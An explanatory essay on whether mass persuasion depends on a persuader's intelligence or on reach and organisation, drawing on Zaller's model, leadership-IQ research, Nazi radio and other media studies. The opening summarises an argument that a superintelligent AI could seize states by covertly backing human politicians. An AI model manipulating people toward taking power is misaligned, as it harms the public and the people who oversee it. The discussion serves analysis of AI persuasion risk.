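# What drives mass persuasion: the persuader's intelligence, or reach and organisation

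## The question and how persuasion is measured

Mass persuasion is the use of messages to try to change what large numbers of people think or do. Political scientists, economists, psychologists and advertisers have studied it, mostly by checking whether a given broadcast, leaflet or phone call changed what its recipients thought or did. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of that work, defines a persuasive communication as a message from a sender with at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. The definition excludes payment and coercion but includes plain information, so an accurate account of a candidate's voting record counts as persuasion just as a slogan does.

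Researchers disagree about what makes a mass persuader succeed, and the answer affects forecasts about AI. If success depends mainly on the persuader's intelligence, an AI system far more intelligent than any human should be far more persuasive. In an October 2023 post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that because Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte took over states with only human abilities, a superintelligence working through human proxies could do so too.

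Sceptics answer that history's mass persuaders were not its cleverest people. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) observes that physicists do not run the world, and he traces power to the authority and trust that bring many people to cooperate with a leader. *Levels of superpersuasion* adds that personality cults have relied heavily on distribution, such as posters all over a city, and that this distribution may account for most of their persuasive effect. In an earlier review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, discussed in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis made the general objection that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

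Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "persuasive", which can describe either the share of listeners who change their minds or the total number who do. Someone who wins over one listener in ten in person has a higher success rate than a radio station that shifts one in five hundred, but the station may well change more minds because it reaches more people.

### What a persuader can have

*Cognitive sophistication* means the persuader's general intelligence, knowledge and skill at working out what will persuade a listener. *Reach* is the number of people a persuader can put a message in front of, while *exposure* means a person actually receives it. A television channel reaches every home with a set, but only the people who watch are exposed to its messages. *Organisation* covers the people, local groups, money and routines that spread a message repeatedly and turn agreement into joint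 action. *Messaging* is the content and form of what the persuader says.

These factors overlap, most awkwardly because skill can bring reach. A gifted speaker may talk his way into a newspaper column or the leadership of a party, and so gain an audience that a less skilled speaker with the same opinions would lack. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* relies on this route in its scenario of an AI that backs several ambitious politicians and puts more effort behind the ones who make progress.

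Messaging is easier to separate from cleverness, because people can copy a message or find a good one by trial and error. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an experiment by Bertrand and colleagues, who randomly varied the letters that a South African lender sent to its customers. The picture had a large effect on how many customers took out a loan, while a comparison with competitors' offers did not. The lender could keep using the better picture without anyone understanding why it worked.

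It is also hard to separate a persuader's knowledge from the volume of information it delivers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports experiments in which AI systems out-argued expert human persuaders, largely by delivering more information faster. After coaching, the experts could tie an AI that was limited to human speed and message length. Typing speed is not part of working out what will persuade a listener, but a persuader has to know the facts before it can deliver them.

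### Receiving a message and accepting it

An older tradition in psychology focused on what happens once somebody is listening. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on AI-driven persuasion, takes a list of what makes persuasion effective from 1953 work by Carl Hovland and colleagues. The list includes the communicator's trustworthiness and apparent intentions, the content, the audience's predispositions (what listeners believed or wanted before the message arrived), and how long the response lasts, but not the size of the audience.

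The political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, models persuasion in two steps. People first *receive* a message, meaning that it reaches them and they understand it, and then *accept* or reject it. A message changes opinion only if people both receive and accept it, so even a good message has no effect if nobody receives it. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), a reassessment of the book, Zaller calls it mainly a synthesis and lists its older sources, including 1968 work by the psychologist William McGuire.

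Two of the axioms in the one-page summary *John Zaller's RAS Model* have opposite effects when a message is unwelcome. People who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to receive messages about it. But people resist arguments that clash with their predispositions only if they know enough to notice the clash, and engaged people tend to know more. The people who are easiest to reach can therefore be the hardest to persuade. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of inattentive citizens receive an unwelcome message and 50% of those accept it; that 50% of moderately attentive citizens receive it and 30% of those accept it; and that 90% of highly attentive citizens receive it and 10% of those accept it. The message then persuades 10% of the first group, 15% of the second and 9% of the third. A campaign that chose its audience by reception alone or acceptance alone would miss the moderately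 attentive, the group it was most likely to persuade.

The remaining axioms of the Receive-Accept-Sample model describe how people respond when an interviewer asks for an opinion. They average over a "sample" of considerations that come quickly to mind, and recent ones come quickest. A shift in a poll taken just after a broadcast may therefore partly reflect fresh memory. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the reception and acceptance steps to a public that receives two opposing flows of messages, where one side's gains may cancel the other's.

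The reception half of Zaller's model holds up better than the acceptance half. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested both on a survey of 3,609 Canadian voters during the 1988 election, which the parties fought almost entirely over a free trade agreement with the United States. Of the most politically aware third, 65% knew where the parties stood on closer ties with the United States, against 30% of the least aware third. The model also predicts that, among people who received the messages, the more aware would follow their predispositions more closely. They did not, and the estimated interaction was statistically insignificant and had the wrong sign. The test covers only one election. Dobrzynska and Blais accept that a defender of the model could dispute how intense or familiar the messages were, but they regard that flexibility as a weakness of the theory.

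Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, challenges the acceptance step more strongly. He claims that everyone responds to persuasive information by moving in the same direction by about the same amount, which leaves little room for one group to accept a message while another rejects it. If he is right, acceptance looks more like a small change in nearly every recipient's view, and the number of recipients matters more. The two steps remain distinct either way, because people can't update on information they never received.

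Much of the evidence on AI persuasion covers only the second step. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) note that almost all such studies measure how persuasive a model is once people are reading its output, and that laboratory studies exclude the competition for attention by design. They include the first step, reception, and base their cost estimates on both.

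### The persuasion rate

To compare a leaflet with a television channel, researchers need a measure that separates how well a message works from how many people got it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report results, where they can, as a *persuasion rate*: the share of people who changed their behaviour because of a message, among those who received it and would not otherwise have acted. With a treatment group T, which the persuader targets, and a control group C, which it does not, the formula is

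f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

- f is the persuasion rate, in percent.
- yT and yC are the shares of each group that do the thing in question, such as voting.
- eT and eC are the shares of each group that received the message.
- y0 is the share that would have done it had there been no message at all.

The formula can be derived from y, the share of each group that acts. In each group, a share y0 would act without the message. Of the remaining 1 − y0, a share e receives the message, and a fraction f of those recipients acts because of it. So y = y0 + e × f × (1 − y0), with f expressed here as a fraction. Subtracting the control group's equation from the treatment group's cancels the first term and leaves yT − yC = (eT − eC) × f × (1 − y0). Solving for f gives the formula.

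Dividing by the share of people reached and the share not already persuaded can greatly change the estimate. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give a hypothetical example in which mailers raise turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the targeted voters received a mailer and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is f = 100 × 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2) = 50%. This means the mailers persuaded half of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted. Both sides of the dispute about intelligence could cite such a campaign, one for its high persuasion rate and the other for its small effect on turnout.

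In the 1920s Harold Gosnell sent 3,000 people a card reminding them to register to vote, and 42% registered, against 33% of 2,700 people who got no card. If everyone in the first group read the card, the persuasion rate is 100 × 0.09/0.67, or 13.4%. Some of them surely didn't read it. When DellaVigna and Gentzkow lack data on who read what, as they often do, they set eT − eC to 1, which makes the figure a lower bound.

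Other errors push the rate up. Researchers seldom observe y0, so they usually use yC instead. This makes little difference if hardly anyone in the control group got the message or if the effect is small. Otherwise, a persuasive message raises yC above y0, so 1 − yC is too small and f is too large. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* finds that the commonly used version of the measure often overstates the true causal rate.

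Exposure is also hard to measure when researchers can only ask people what they watched. Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, blamed this measurement error, along with weak research designs, for a long run of studies that found almost no media effects. After correcting for the error, he found several strong effects of media exposure in data from the 1980 US presidential campaign, especially for network television news. Poor measurement of exposure can therefore make reach look unimportant when it matters a good deal.

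### Counting the people changed

The persuasion rate describes a message among its recipients. To get from there to the number of people changed takes a product of four factors:

people changed = audience × share exposed × effect per exposure × share of the effect that lasts

*Effect per exposure* is the average change among everyone who received the message, including those who would have acted anyway. It equals the persuasion rate multiplied by 1 − y0. The imaginary mailers above had a persuasion rate of 50%, and only a fifth of voters were left to persuade, so their effect per exposure is 10 percentage points.

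In a hypothetical comparison, one persuader is a broadcaster with an ordinary message, and the other is 50 times more persuasive with each listener but has a small following.

| | Broadcaster | Skilled persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | 20,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Share exposed | 50% | 50% |
| Effect per exposure | 0.2 points | 10 points |
| Share of effect that lasts | 40% | 40% |
| People changed | 8,000 | 400 |

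The broadcaster persuades twenty times as many people, because its audience is a thousand times larger and its effect is only fifty times smaller. The skilled persuader cannot close that gap by arguing better, because matching the broadcaster with an audience of 20,000 would take an effect of 200 percentage points, and the maximum is 100. The skilled persuader could match the broadcaster by reaching 400,000 people with the same effect.

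This example is not evidence for reach, because its outcome follows from the audiences chosen for it. Doubling either the audience or the effect per exposure doubles the number of people changed. Three facts missing from the product could settle the dispute: how much each factor varies between real persuaders, how hard each is to raise, and whether raising one also raises another.

Audience size appears to vary more than effect per exposure, because it ranges from one person to hundreds of millions while effect per exposure has a ceiling. But messages can still differ greatly in relative effect, because many do almost nothing. DellaVigna and Gentzkow cite reviews of advertising experiments in which a large share of advertisements had no detectable effect. A message worth ten points has a thousand times the effect of one worth 0.01 points.

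Large effects also need not come from a clever persuader. In a 1998 get-out-the-vote experiment in New Haven, Alan Gerber and Donald Green delivered the same content by post and in person. The persuasion rate was 1.0% for the mailers and 15.6% for the doorstep visits. The method of delivery caused this more than fifteenfold difference, but exposure to the better method was limited because canvassers reached only 27% of the households they were meant to visit.

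The share of the effect that lasts also varies, and a figure for it means little unless it states when the effect was measured. Chen and colleagues measured support for immigrants' access to tuition and benefits on a five-point scale. A conversation with a chatbot raised support by 0.363 points immediately and by 0.206 points five weeks later, so about 57% of the effect remained. The effect of a video of a teacher telling his own story fell from 0.349 to 0.196 points, so about 56% remained. On this issue, at least, the chatbot's effect was about as durable as the video's.

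A 10% rise in any factor brings a 10% rise in people changed, so a persuader with a budget should spend it on whichever factor is cheapest to raise by 10%. For most of history, money could buy printing presses and airtime more easily than it could buy talent. *Artificial Influence* considers how that might change if a company sold AI persuasion as a service, since money might then be the only thing a persuader needed.

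The hardest question to settle is whether one factor increases another. Suppose a brilliant speaker starts with twenty listeners and ends up with twenty million because people keep coming back and bringing friends. When the factors are multiplied together, nearly all of the gain is counted under audience, although the speaker's skill caused it. Reach can also improve the message, since a large broadcaster can hire good writers and has enough viewers to test one message against another. Separating these effects requires cases where one factor changed while the others stayed the same, either in a randomised experiment or in a *natural experiment*, where an accident of geography or timing stands in for random assignment. Comparing successful persuaders with unsuccessful ones will not separate them.

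The product also doesn't measure whether people act together, which is what many persuaders want. People can change their opinions without acting on them. Zaller cites work by Gabriel Lenz showing that American presidents and presidential candidates can lead their party's supporters to adopt new positions on major issues, but that the supporters then give those positions little weight when they vote. A strike or an uprising requires more than a vote does, because each participant needs some confidence that others will turn up.

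The broadcaster's advantage shrinks here because its 8,000 converts are only one in 2,500 of its audience, and they are probably scattered across a country and unaware of each other. The skilled persuader's 400 converts are one in 50, and they could all meet in one hall if they live in the same town.

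## How intelligent successful leaders and propagandists have been

Nobody has tested the intelligence of mass persuaders as a group and compared their scores with how well they do, but psychologists have done this many times for leaders. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 independent samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. It rose to 0.27 after they corrected for range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when a study covers only people with similar scores, such as managers whom a firm has already screened.

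Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so intelligence accounts for between 4% and 7% of the differences in leadership. Personality, experience, circumstances, luck and measurement error make up the rest. If both traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.27 means that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people will be the better leader about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

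The meta-analysis by Judge and colleagues found stronger correlations between intelligence and leadership when other people judged the leader's intelligence than when the leader took a written test. Observers may credit somebody with intelligence partly because he is in charge. The correlation between tested intelligence and other people's ratings of the leader was only 0.17, which means that tested intelligence accounts for less than 3% of the variation in those ratings. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, cite that figure but suspect that the relationship is curved. If intelligence helps up to some point and then hurts, a straight line fitted to the data will be flatter than either half of the curve.

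### Why a leader might be too clever for the group

The idea of a curve comes from a theory the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton published in 1985. He built it in four models, each adding one assumption to the last. The models use an IQ scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 16.

The simplest model assumes that a person's influence depends on the share of the group they outscore. Someone with an IQ of 100 outscores half the population, someone at 116 outscores 84%, and someone at 132 outscores 98%. The first 16 IQ points above 100 therefore add 34 percentage points, and the next 16 add only 14. Simonton's own summary, in *Abstracts 1-199*, is that extra intelligence makes almost no difference beyond an IQ of about 120 but never does any harm.

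In the next model, people may also fail to understand a leader far more intelligent than they are. Simonton puts the limit at about one standard deviation, or 16 IQ points, so a leader can influence only people who score less than 16 points below him. This range includes the most people when it is centred on the average, from 92 to 108, so the best IQ for a leader in this model is 108.

The third model adds criticism, because people who are more intelligent than the leader can show him up. Simonton subtracts the share of the group above the leader from the share that can follow him. Write *z* for the number of standard deviations by which the leader exceeds the group's average, and N(*z*) for the share of a normal distribution below that point. The leader's influence is then

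[N(z) − N(z − 1)] − [1 − N(z)]

The first bracket is the share who can follow, and the second is the share who can criticise. Setting the slope of the expression to zero gives a peak at z = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.19, which is an IQ of 119.

| Leader's IQ | Can follow the leader | Can criticise the leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 points |
| 108 | 38% | 31% | 7 points |
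| 119 | 31% | 12% | 19 points |
| 130 | 16% | 3% | 13 points |
| 140 | 6% | 1% | 5 points |

The last model allows for groups with different averages. If a group's average IQ is 110, the best IQ for its leader is about 129. Depending on the version, Simonton's models put the ideal leader between 8 and 20 points above the followers.

Simonton was modelling personal influence within groups, but a listener who sees through a radio speaker usually can't interrupt him in front of the rest of the audience. If critics can't be heard at all, the second bracket drops out and the best IQ falls back to 108. The model therefore implies that a broadcaster without rivals needs less intelligence than the chairman of a committee.

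The most doubtful assumption seems to be that leaders speak at their own level. Antonakis and colleagues defend it by arguing that a leader who simplifies may sound condescending to less intelligent listeners and unsophisticated to his equals. But they accept that if a leader could simplify without losing either group, comprehension would stop mattering and the simplest model would apply again, with intelligence bringing diminishing returns but no penalty.

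### The test of the curve

Antonakis and colleagues, who include Simonton, tested the theory on mid-level managers, mostly from multinational companies. They collected leadership ratings for 379 managers and had complete data for 171 of them, including scores on the Wonderlic, a twelve-minute intelligence test. The managers averaged the equivalent of an IQ of 111. About eight people rated each manager anonymously, mostly subordinates, along with peers and a supervisor. The company's human resources office supplied the raters' names, so the managers could not choose who rated them.

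The raters answered questions about behaviour that people associate with good leadership, such as inspiring others, setting a strategy and helping staff reach their goals. The analysis adjusted for personality, age, sex, company, country and year. On the assumption that the managers' subordinates averaged about 106, the theory predicted a peak at 124. The estimated curve rose steeply at lower scores, peaked at about 120 and then fell. The downward bend was statistically significant for eight of the ten kinds of effective leadership, though for one of them only at a looser threshold. There was no matching curve for ineffective leadership, which the theory had also predicted.

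Even the curved relationship was weak. Averaged over all the leadership measures, a straight-line effect of intelligence added half a percentage point to the variation that the other individual traits explained, and the curve added 3.4 points more. The falling part of the curve is also based on few people. The scores were roughly normally distributed, which implies that only about ten of the 171 managers had an IQ above 130. Removing the one possible outlier strengthened the result, but a sample with many more high scorers would be a better test.

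Brown and colleagues (2021) looked for the same kind of penalty in longitudinal data on people whose ability had been measured in youth. They found no downside to higher ability, and no threshold above which it stopped helping, across a wide range of occupational, educational, health and social outcomes. The two results can both be true, because a very intelligent manager may do well in his career while his subordinates find him hard to follow. Antonakis and colleagues also stress that their ratings measured perceived leadership, which can differ from actual performance.

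### Monarchs and presidents

Research on rulers is closer to mass politics, but it relies on estimates of intelligence because hardly any rulers took a test. Simonton (2018), in *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance*, reviews his work on 342 European monarchs and on US presidents. Among the monarchs, estimated intelligence correlated at 0.67 with ratings of leadership, but the raters knew whom they were rating and may have judged some monarchs more intelligent because they were successful.

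Researchers removed the names from biographical material on the presidents and asked independent raters which adjectives fitted each man. Simonton grouped some of the adjectives into a trait he calls Intellectual Brilliance, which correlated at 0.56 with experts' ratings of presidential greatness. Estimates of the presidents' IQs correlated less strongly with those ratings, at 0.31 to 0.34. Intellectual Brilliance covers much more than intelligence, because "wide interests", "artistic", "inventive" and "curious" all count for more in it than "intelligent".

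Greatness in office is also a different achievement from winning votes. Warren Harding had the lowest Intellectual Brilliance score of any president, two standard deviations below their average, yet Americans elected him. Simonton points out that the Democrats had held the White House for two terms, which favoured any Republican. Antonakis and colleagues report that the brightest presidents have tended to enter office with the narrowest victories. They quote a 1969 remark by the psychologist Cecil Gibb that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". The size of a victory is more relevant to persuasion than greatness in office, and by that measure high intelligence seems not to help and may be a slight handicap.

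An older study by Simonton fits this. In the 1920s, Catharine Cox estimated the IQs of 301 eminent people and found that the more eminent ones were more intelligent. Simonton reanalysed her data and traced that correlation to flaws in the data and a bias in how her sample was spread over time. He also found that the creators in her sample, such as writers and scientists, were more intelligent than the leaders.

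### The Nuremberg scores

Few propagandists have taken an intelligence test, but the leading Nazis awaiting trial at Nuremberg did. Gustave Gilbert, the prison psychologist, gave them a German adaptation of the Wechsler-Bellevue, a widely used test at the time. According to The Vintage News (2016), the 21 defendants had an average IQ of 128, a level that only about 2.2% of people reach. Hjalmar Schacht, who had run Germany's central bank, scored highest at 143, and Hermann Göring scored 138.

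Two of the Nuremberg defendants were professional propagandists. Hans Fritzsche, whom Famous Trials lists as head of the Radio Division in Goebbels's propaganda ministry, had an IQ score of 130, almost exactly the group's average. Julius Streicher, the publisher of the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, scored 106, the lowest in History Room's table. The next lowest, the security chief Ernst Kaltenbrunner, scored 113. Streicher's score was only a little above the population average, yet he spread hatred to a national readership for two decades.

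His score shows that a man of ordinary measured intelligence could run a notorious propaganda newspaper, but not how persuasive the newspaper was or whether a cleverer publisher would have converted more readers. Two cases are also too few to establish an average for propagandists, and the regime's most important ones, Hitler and Goebbels, killed themselves before anybody could test them.

The scores are rough. Translation can make questions easier or harder, and the men were prisoners who faced possible execution. Some may have tried to impress the examiner, and others had reasons to seem impaired. Rudolf Hess claimed to have lost his memory, although his intelligence was normal and in some respects above average, according to a medical report in the tribunal's records, reproduced by PHDN. Mental illness probably doesn't explain Streicher's low score, since PHDN's *Report of Examination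 of Defendant Streicher* (1945) records the psychiatrists' unanimous finding that he was sane.

The examiners were personally involved with their subjects. The publisher's description of Gilbert's *Nuremberg Diary* (1971 edition) advertises his informal approach and constant access to the prisoners. USHMM's *Manuscript of Douglas M. Kelley* describes how the psychiatrist Kelley became friendly with Göring and called him "brilliant", while Gilbert called him an "intelligent but sadistic egotist". They disagreed much more about his character than about his intelligence, which makes the high scores somewhat more credible.

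### Simple speech and simple speakers

If listeners can't follow a speaker who is far more intelligent than they are, candidates who speak simply should have an advantage in elections. Political psychologists study this with a measure called integrative complexity, which scores a passage from 1 to 7. The score is low if the speaker considers only one side of a question, and higher if the speaker recognises several considerations and connects them.

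Thoemmes and Conway (2007), in *The Integrative Complexity of 41 U.S. Presidents*, scored the complexity of State of the Union addresses from presidents' first terms. Complexity tended to drop towards the end of the term, as the next election approached. That timing suggests that presidents or their advisers expect simplicity to win votes, but *Does Complex or Simple Rhetoric Win Elections?* (Conway and colleagues, 2012), a study of campaigns, did not find that the simpler candidate generally wins.

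The drop within a single term matters more here than the contest between candidates, because it compares each president with himself. A president does not become much less intelligent in three years, so a change in his speeches must come mostly from his situation, his strategy or his speechwriters. For the same reason, we can't judge a politician's intelligence from his vocabulary. A plain slogan may come from someone who can't manage anything longer, or from someone who understands the issue well and has worked out which part the audience will remember.

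In Simonton's theory, leaders are penalised for speech that is too sophisticated. An intelligent speaker can avoid this penalty by speaking plainly, which weakens the case that high intelligence is a disadvantage. A less intelligent speaker cannot invent a good argument as easily, although he can copy one or hire somebody to write it.

### Successes without failures

Sceptics who point to unremarkable minds among history's great persuaders are looking only at the people who succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 very clever people and 9,000 others try to become demagogues. If 5% of the clever ones and 1% of the others succeed, there will be 50 clever demagogues and 90 ordinary ones. A historian who studied only those 140 would find that nearly two-thirds were not especially clever and might conclude that cleverness doesn't matter, even though it made success five times as likely.

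The Nuremberg defendants' high average score on intelligence tests doesn't show that intelligence helped the Nazis win Germany over. Most of the defendants were ministers, officers and administrators, and many governments fill those posts with people who do well on tests. To learn whether intelligence helped the Nazis persuade people, a researcher would also need scores for the leaders of the rival parties they beat and of the many small nationalist groups that failed, but unsuccessful leaders are rarely given intelligence tests.

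Studying only successful people can also hide a link between talent and success. A less talented speaker needs more luck or a stronger organisation to become famous. Among the famous, these advantages tend to offset differences in talent, so the cleverest look no more successful than the rest. The studies of managers and presidents have a version of this problem, since everyone in them had already won a leadership post.

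Another problem is that most of these studies measure reputation, such as ratings by a leader's staff, rather than how many people the leader persuaded. Even experts' ratings may reflect a stereotype of a great leader. In a 1986 experiment that Simonton summarises, students rated presidents without knowing who they were, based on a few facts such as their years in office and whether they had fought a war. The students' ratings closely matched those of historians.

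Finally, these results all come from humans, so they provide little evidence about a mind far outside the human range. The managers who took the Wonderlic scored between about 82 and 146. If the straight line from Judge and colleagues' correlation of 0.27 held far beyond that range, a persuader ten standard deviations above average in intelligence would be 2.7 standard deviations better than average at leading people. About one person in 300 is that good, which is impressive but not superhuman. If Simonton's curve held, the persuader would have almost no influence, because nobody could understand it. Neither projection deserves much trust. The curve is especially doubtful for a persuader that can adjust its language to each listener, and AI systems have already out-argued expert human persuaders in experiments Clark reports.

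## What happened when propagandists gained or lost a broadcast audience

A propagandist can gain or lose a radio station overnight while his intelligence stays almost the same, so such gains and losses can serve as natural experiments on reach. Comparing votes before and after is not enough, because the events that give someone a station, such as a coup or an appointment to high office, also affect votes in other ways.

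Economists separate a station's influence from the effects of national events by comparing places. Radio and television signals weaken with distance and hills block them, so some towns receive a station while similar towns do not. Software can predict the signal strength in each town from the transmitters' position and power and the shape of the land. A national event such as a bank failure should affect both kinds of town, but if a station changes its audience's politics, votes should shift more where the signal is strong.

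The comparison is fair only if signal strength is unrelated to anything else that affected votes at the time. Broadcasters usually put transmitters near big cities, where people read more newspapers and do different jobs, so researchers have to adjust for these differences. They can then check whether signal strength correlates with things it could not have caused, such as the results of elections held before the station carried any politics.

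### German radio before and after January 1933

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) applied this method to 958 German districts and the five parliamentary elections from 1928 to March 1933. The political content of German radio changed twice in those years. A 1926 regulation had banned political content, and stations broadcast concerts, plays and lectures. The first change came in 1929, when the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against Germany's First World War reparations and the democratic Weimar government used radio to campaign against it. From then on political broadcasts favoured the government. In the 1930 campaign every major party got airtime except the Nazis and the Communists. Nazis spoke on air three times before the election of July 1932 and not at all before the one in November.

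On 30 January 1933 President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor, which gave Hitler control of the radio. He had never had access to it before, and he spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the election of 5 March. Nazi officials made 28 appearances during that campaign, compared with four in the previous ten years.

No records show how many people listened in each district, so Adena and colleagues used the share of households that paid for a radio subscription, and predicted it from signal strength. The average share was about 19% in 1931 and 26% in 1933, though several people often shared a set. Adena and colleagues then estimated what the Nazi vote would have been if nobody had owned a radio.

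| | September 1930 | March 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of political broadcasts | Weimar government | Nazis |
| Actual Nazi vote | 18.2% | 43.9% |
| Estimated Nazi vote without radio | 22.3% | 41.0% |
| Effect of radio on the Nazi vote | −4.1 points | +2.9 points |

In 1930 radio kept the Nazis well behind the Social Democrats, who won 24.5% of the vote. In 1933 it accounted for about a quarter of the Nazis' gains since November 1932. Adena and colleagues estimate that the same increase in radio subscriptions raised the Nazi vote in 1933 by a little over half as much as it had lowered it in 1930. This is a smaller effect than they claim when they write that one month of Nazi radio undid the effect of four years of Weimar radio.

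The best evidence that radio caused these shifts is that the relationship between signal strength and Nazi gains reversed. Adena and colleagues found that the Nazi vote grew more slowly in 1930 and faster in 1933 in districts with stronger signals, and this held when they used signal strength from any single date between 1928 and 1933. Some other trait of those districts, such as having more voters who disliked the Nazis, could explain this only if it hurt the Nazis in one election and helped them in the other, switching just when the broadcasts did. Signal strength also had no relationship with the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical.

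In January 1933 the Nazis gained control of radio and changed what it broadcast. Hitler and Joseph Goebbels, who ran the party's propaganda, had campaigned in November 1932 with the same abilities and much the same message, and the party had lost votes. Goebbels welcomed the change in his diary: "Radio and press are at our disposal". He later claimed that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio, and some historians suspect that such boasts have led other historians to overrate his propaganda. An effect of 2.9 points in five weeks is too large to dismiss, but far smaller than his claim implies.

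Radio did not bring Hitler to office either. The Nazi vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932 while radio was working against the party, which reached voters through means such as speaking tours and local branches. Hitler became chancellor through negotiations among politicians who thought they could control him, and that office gave him control of radio.

In those five weeks the government also suspended most civil liberties, arrested Communist leaders and restricted the press. Because it did so throughout Germany, comparing districts largely removes the effect of this repression, unless it was harsher where reception was better. But the comparison can't remove the effect of Hitler's new office on how people heard him. A chancellor's speech may persuade listeners who would have switched off the same speech by an opposition politician.

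### Turning voters against a party and winning them over

The persuasion rate, the share of reachable listeners whom a message moved, was 36.8% for Weimar radio in 1930 and 9.8% for Nazi radio in 1933. Both figures assume four voters listening per subscription. Adena and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. The 1933 campaign was shorter and aimed at poor, uneducated workers, few of whom owned a radio. The Nazis also needed votes for one particular party, whereas Weimar radio asked people not to vote for extremists, which they could do by voting for anyone else or staying at home.

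Part of the gap probably comes from the way the rate is calculated. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of an audience would vote for a party if they heard nothing about it. A hostile broadcast that cuts this to 16% and a friendly one that raises it to 24% each change 4 votes in every hundred. But the hostile broadcast could have moved only the 20 people who would have voted for the party, so its persuasion rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%. The friendly broadcast could have moved the other 80, so its rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%.

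This matters when comparing Germany with the two best-known studies of modern television. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared towns where cable companies added Fox News, a conservative American news channel, before the 2000 presidential election with similar towns that got it only afterwards. The Republican vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns that had the channel. Adena and colleagues put the channel's persuasion rate at 12%, close to that of the Nazi campaign.

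*Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) examines NTV, which in 1999 was the only national television channel in Russia independent of the government. About three-quarters of the population could receive it. In that year's parliamentary election, access to NTV lowered the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. The persuasion rate for the message "do not vote for the government party" was 65%. That is a share only of the viewers who would otherwise have voted for the party, and most viewers would not have.

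So a broadcaster can persuade a substantial share of the people open to its message without an exceptional speaker. Most of the political speakers on Weimar radio in 1930 were ministers and party representatives giving talks, and they still reduced the Nazi vote by an estimated four percentage points. These studies also show that the effect on a national result may be small. A gain of half a point for the Republicans could decide the 2000 election because it was almost a tie, but it would not have changed the outcome of most others.

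Charles Coughlin's career shows that turning listeners against one politician is very different from making them follow another. Coughlin was a Catholic priest near Detroit whose radio programme attracted tens of millions of listeners in the 1930s. It mixed attacks on bankers with populist politics and, later, open antisemitism. He supported Franklin Roosevelt in 1932 but then turned against him. Wang (2021) reconstructed Coughlin's network of stations in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* and found that greater exposure to the programme reduced Roosevelt's vote in the 1936 presidential election. The effect was larger in Catholic counties and persisted after Coughlin left the air.

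Coughlin also tried to win votes for an alternative by founding the Union Party with his allies in 1936. The party nominated William Lemke, a North Dakota congressman, for president. Coughlin promised to deliver nine million votes or give up broadcasting. Lemke got fewer than 900,000, about 2% of the total, and carried no state. Even if Coughlin had only ten million listeners and every Lemke voter was one of them, fewer than one listener in ten voted as he asked.

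Weak organisation is one explanation for the party's poor result. The party was only a few months old, had few local branches or experienced workers, and failed to get onto the ballot in a dozen or so states. But even a well-organised party would have struggled. Third parties are at a disadvantage in American presidential elections because a vote for a candidate who can't win may help the voter's least favourite candidate, and Roosevelt was popular enough to carry 46 of the 48 states. The 1936 result therefore shows that a vast audience was not enough for electoral success, but not how many more votes a better-organised party would have won.

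Coughlin's broadcasts seem to have mattered more where another group supplied the organisation. Wang found that the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi group, was more likely to form a branch in places with more exposure to his broadcasts in the late 1930s.

### Listeners who moved the other way

Once the Nazis had abolished rival parties, votes no longer measured support, so Adena and colleagues looked at how ordinary Germans treated their Jewish neighbours. One measure was the number of antisemitic letters that each city's residents sent to *Der Stürmer*, Julius Streicher's newspaper, between 1935 and 1938. Another was the number of Jews deported from each city before deportation became systematic in 1942. Until then, it depended heavily on denunciations by local people.

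On average, a signal one standard deviation stronger, which is a typical difference between cities, increased deportations by 21% and letters by 22%. But the effect depended on whether a city was already hostile to Jews. Adena and colleagues judged this by what happened during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, when many German towns blamed their Jewish residents for the plague and massacred them. In cities with such pogroms, the effect of Nazi radio was roughly three to four times the average. In cities that had a medieval Jewish community but no pogrom, a stronger signal reduced deportations by 28% and letters by 45%.

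Adena and colleagues suggest that people who heard claims about Jews that they knew to be false concluded that the regime was worse than they had thought. They may then have become less willing to denounce neighbours and more willing to hide them. On this account, listeners' predispositions determined the direction of the effect as well as its size. More transmitter power would have made the propaganda less effective in the cities where the regime most needed to persuade people.

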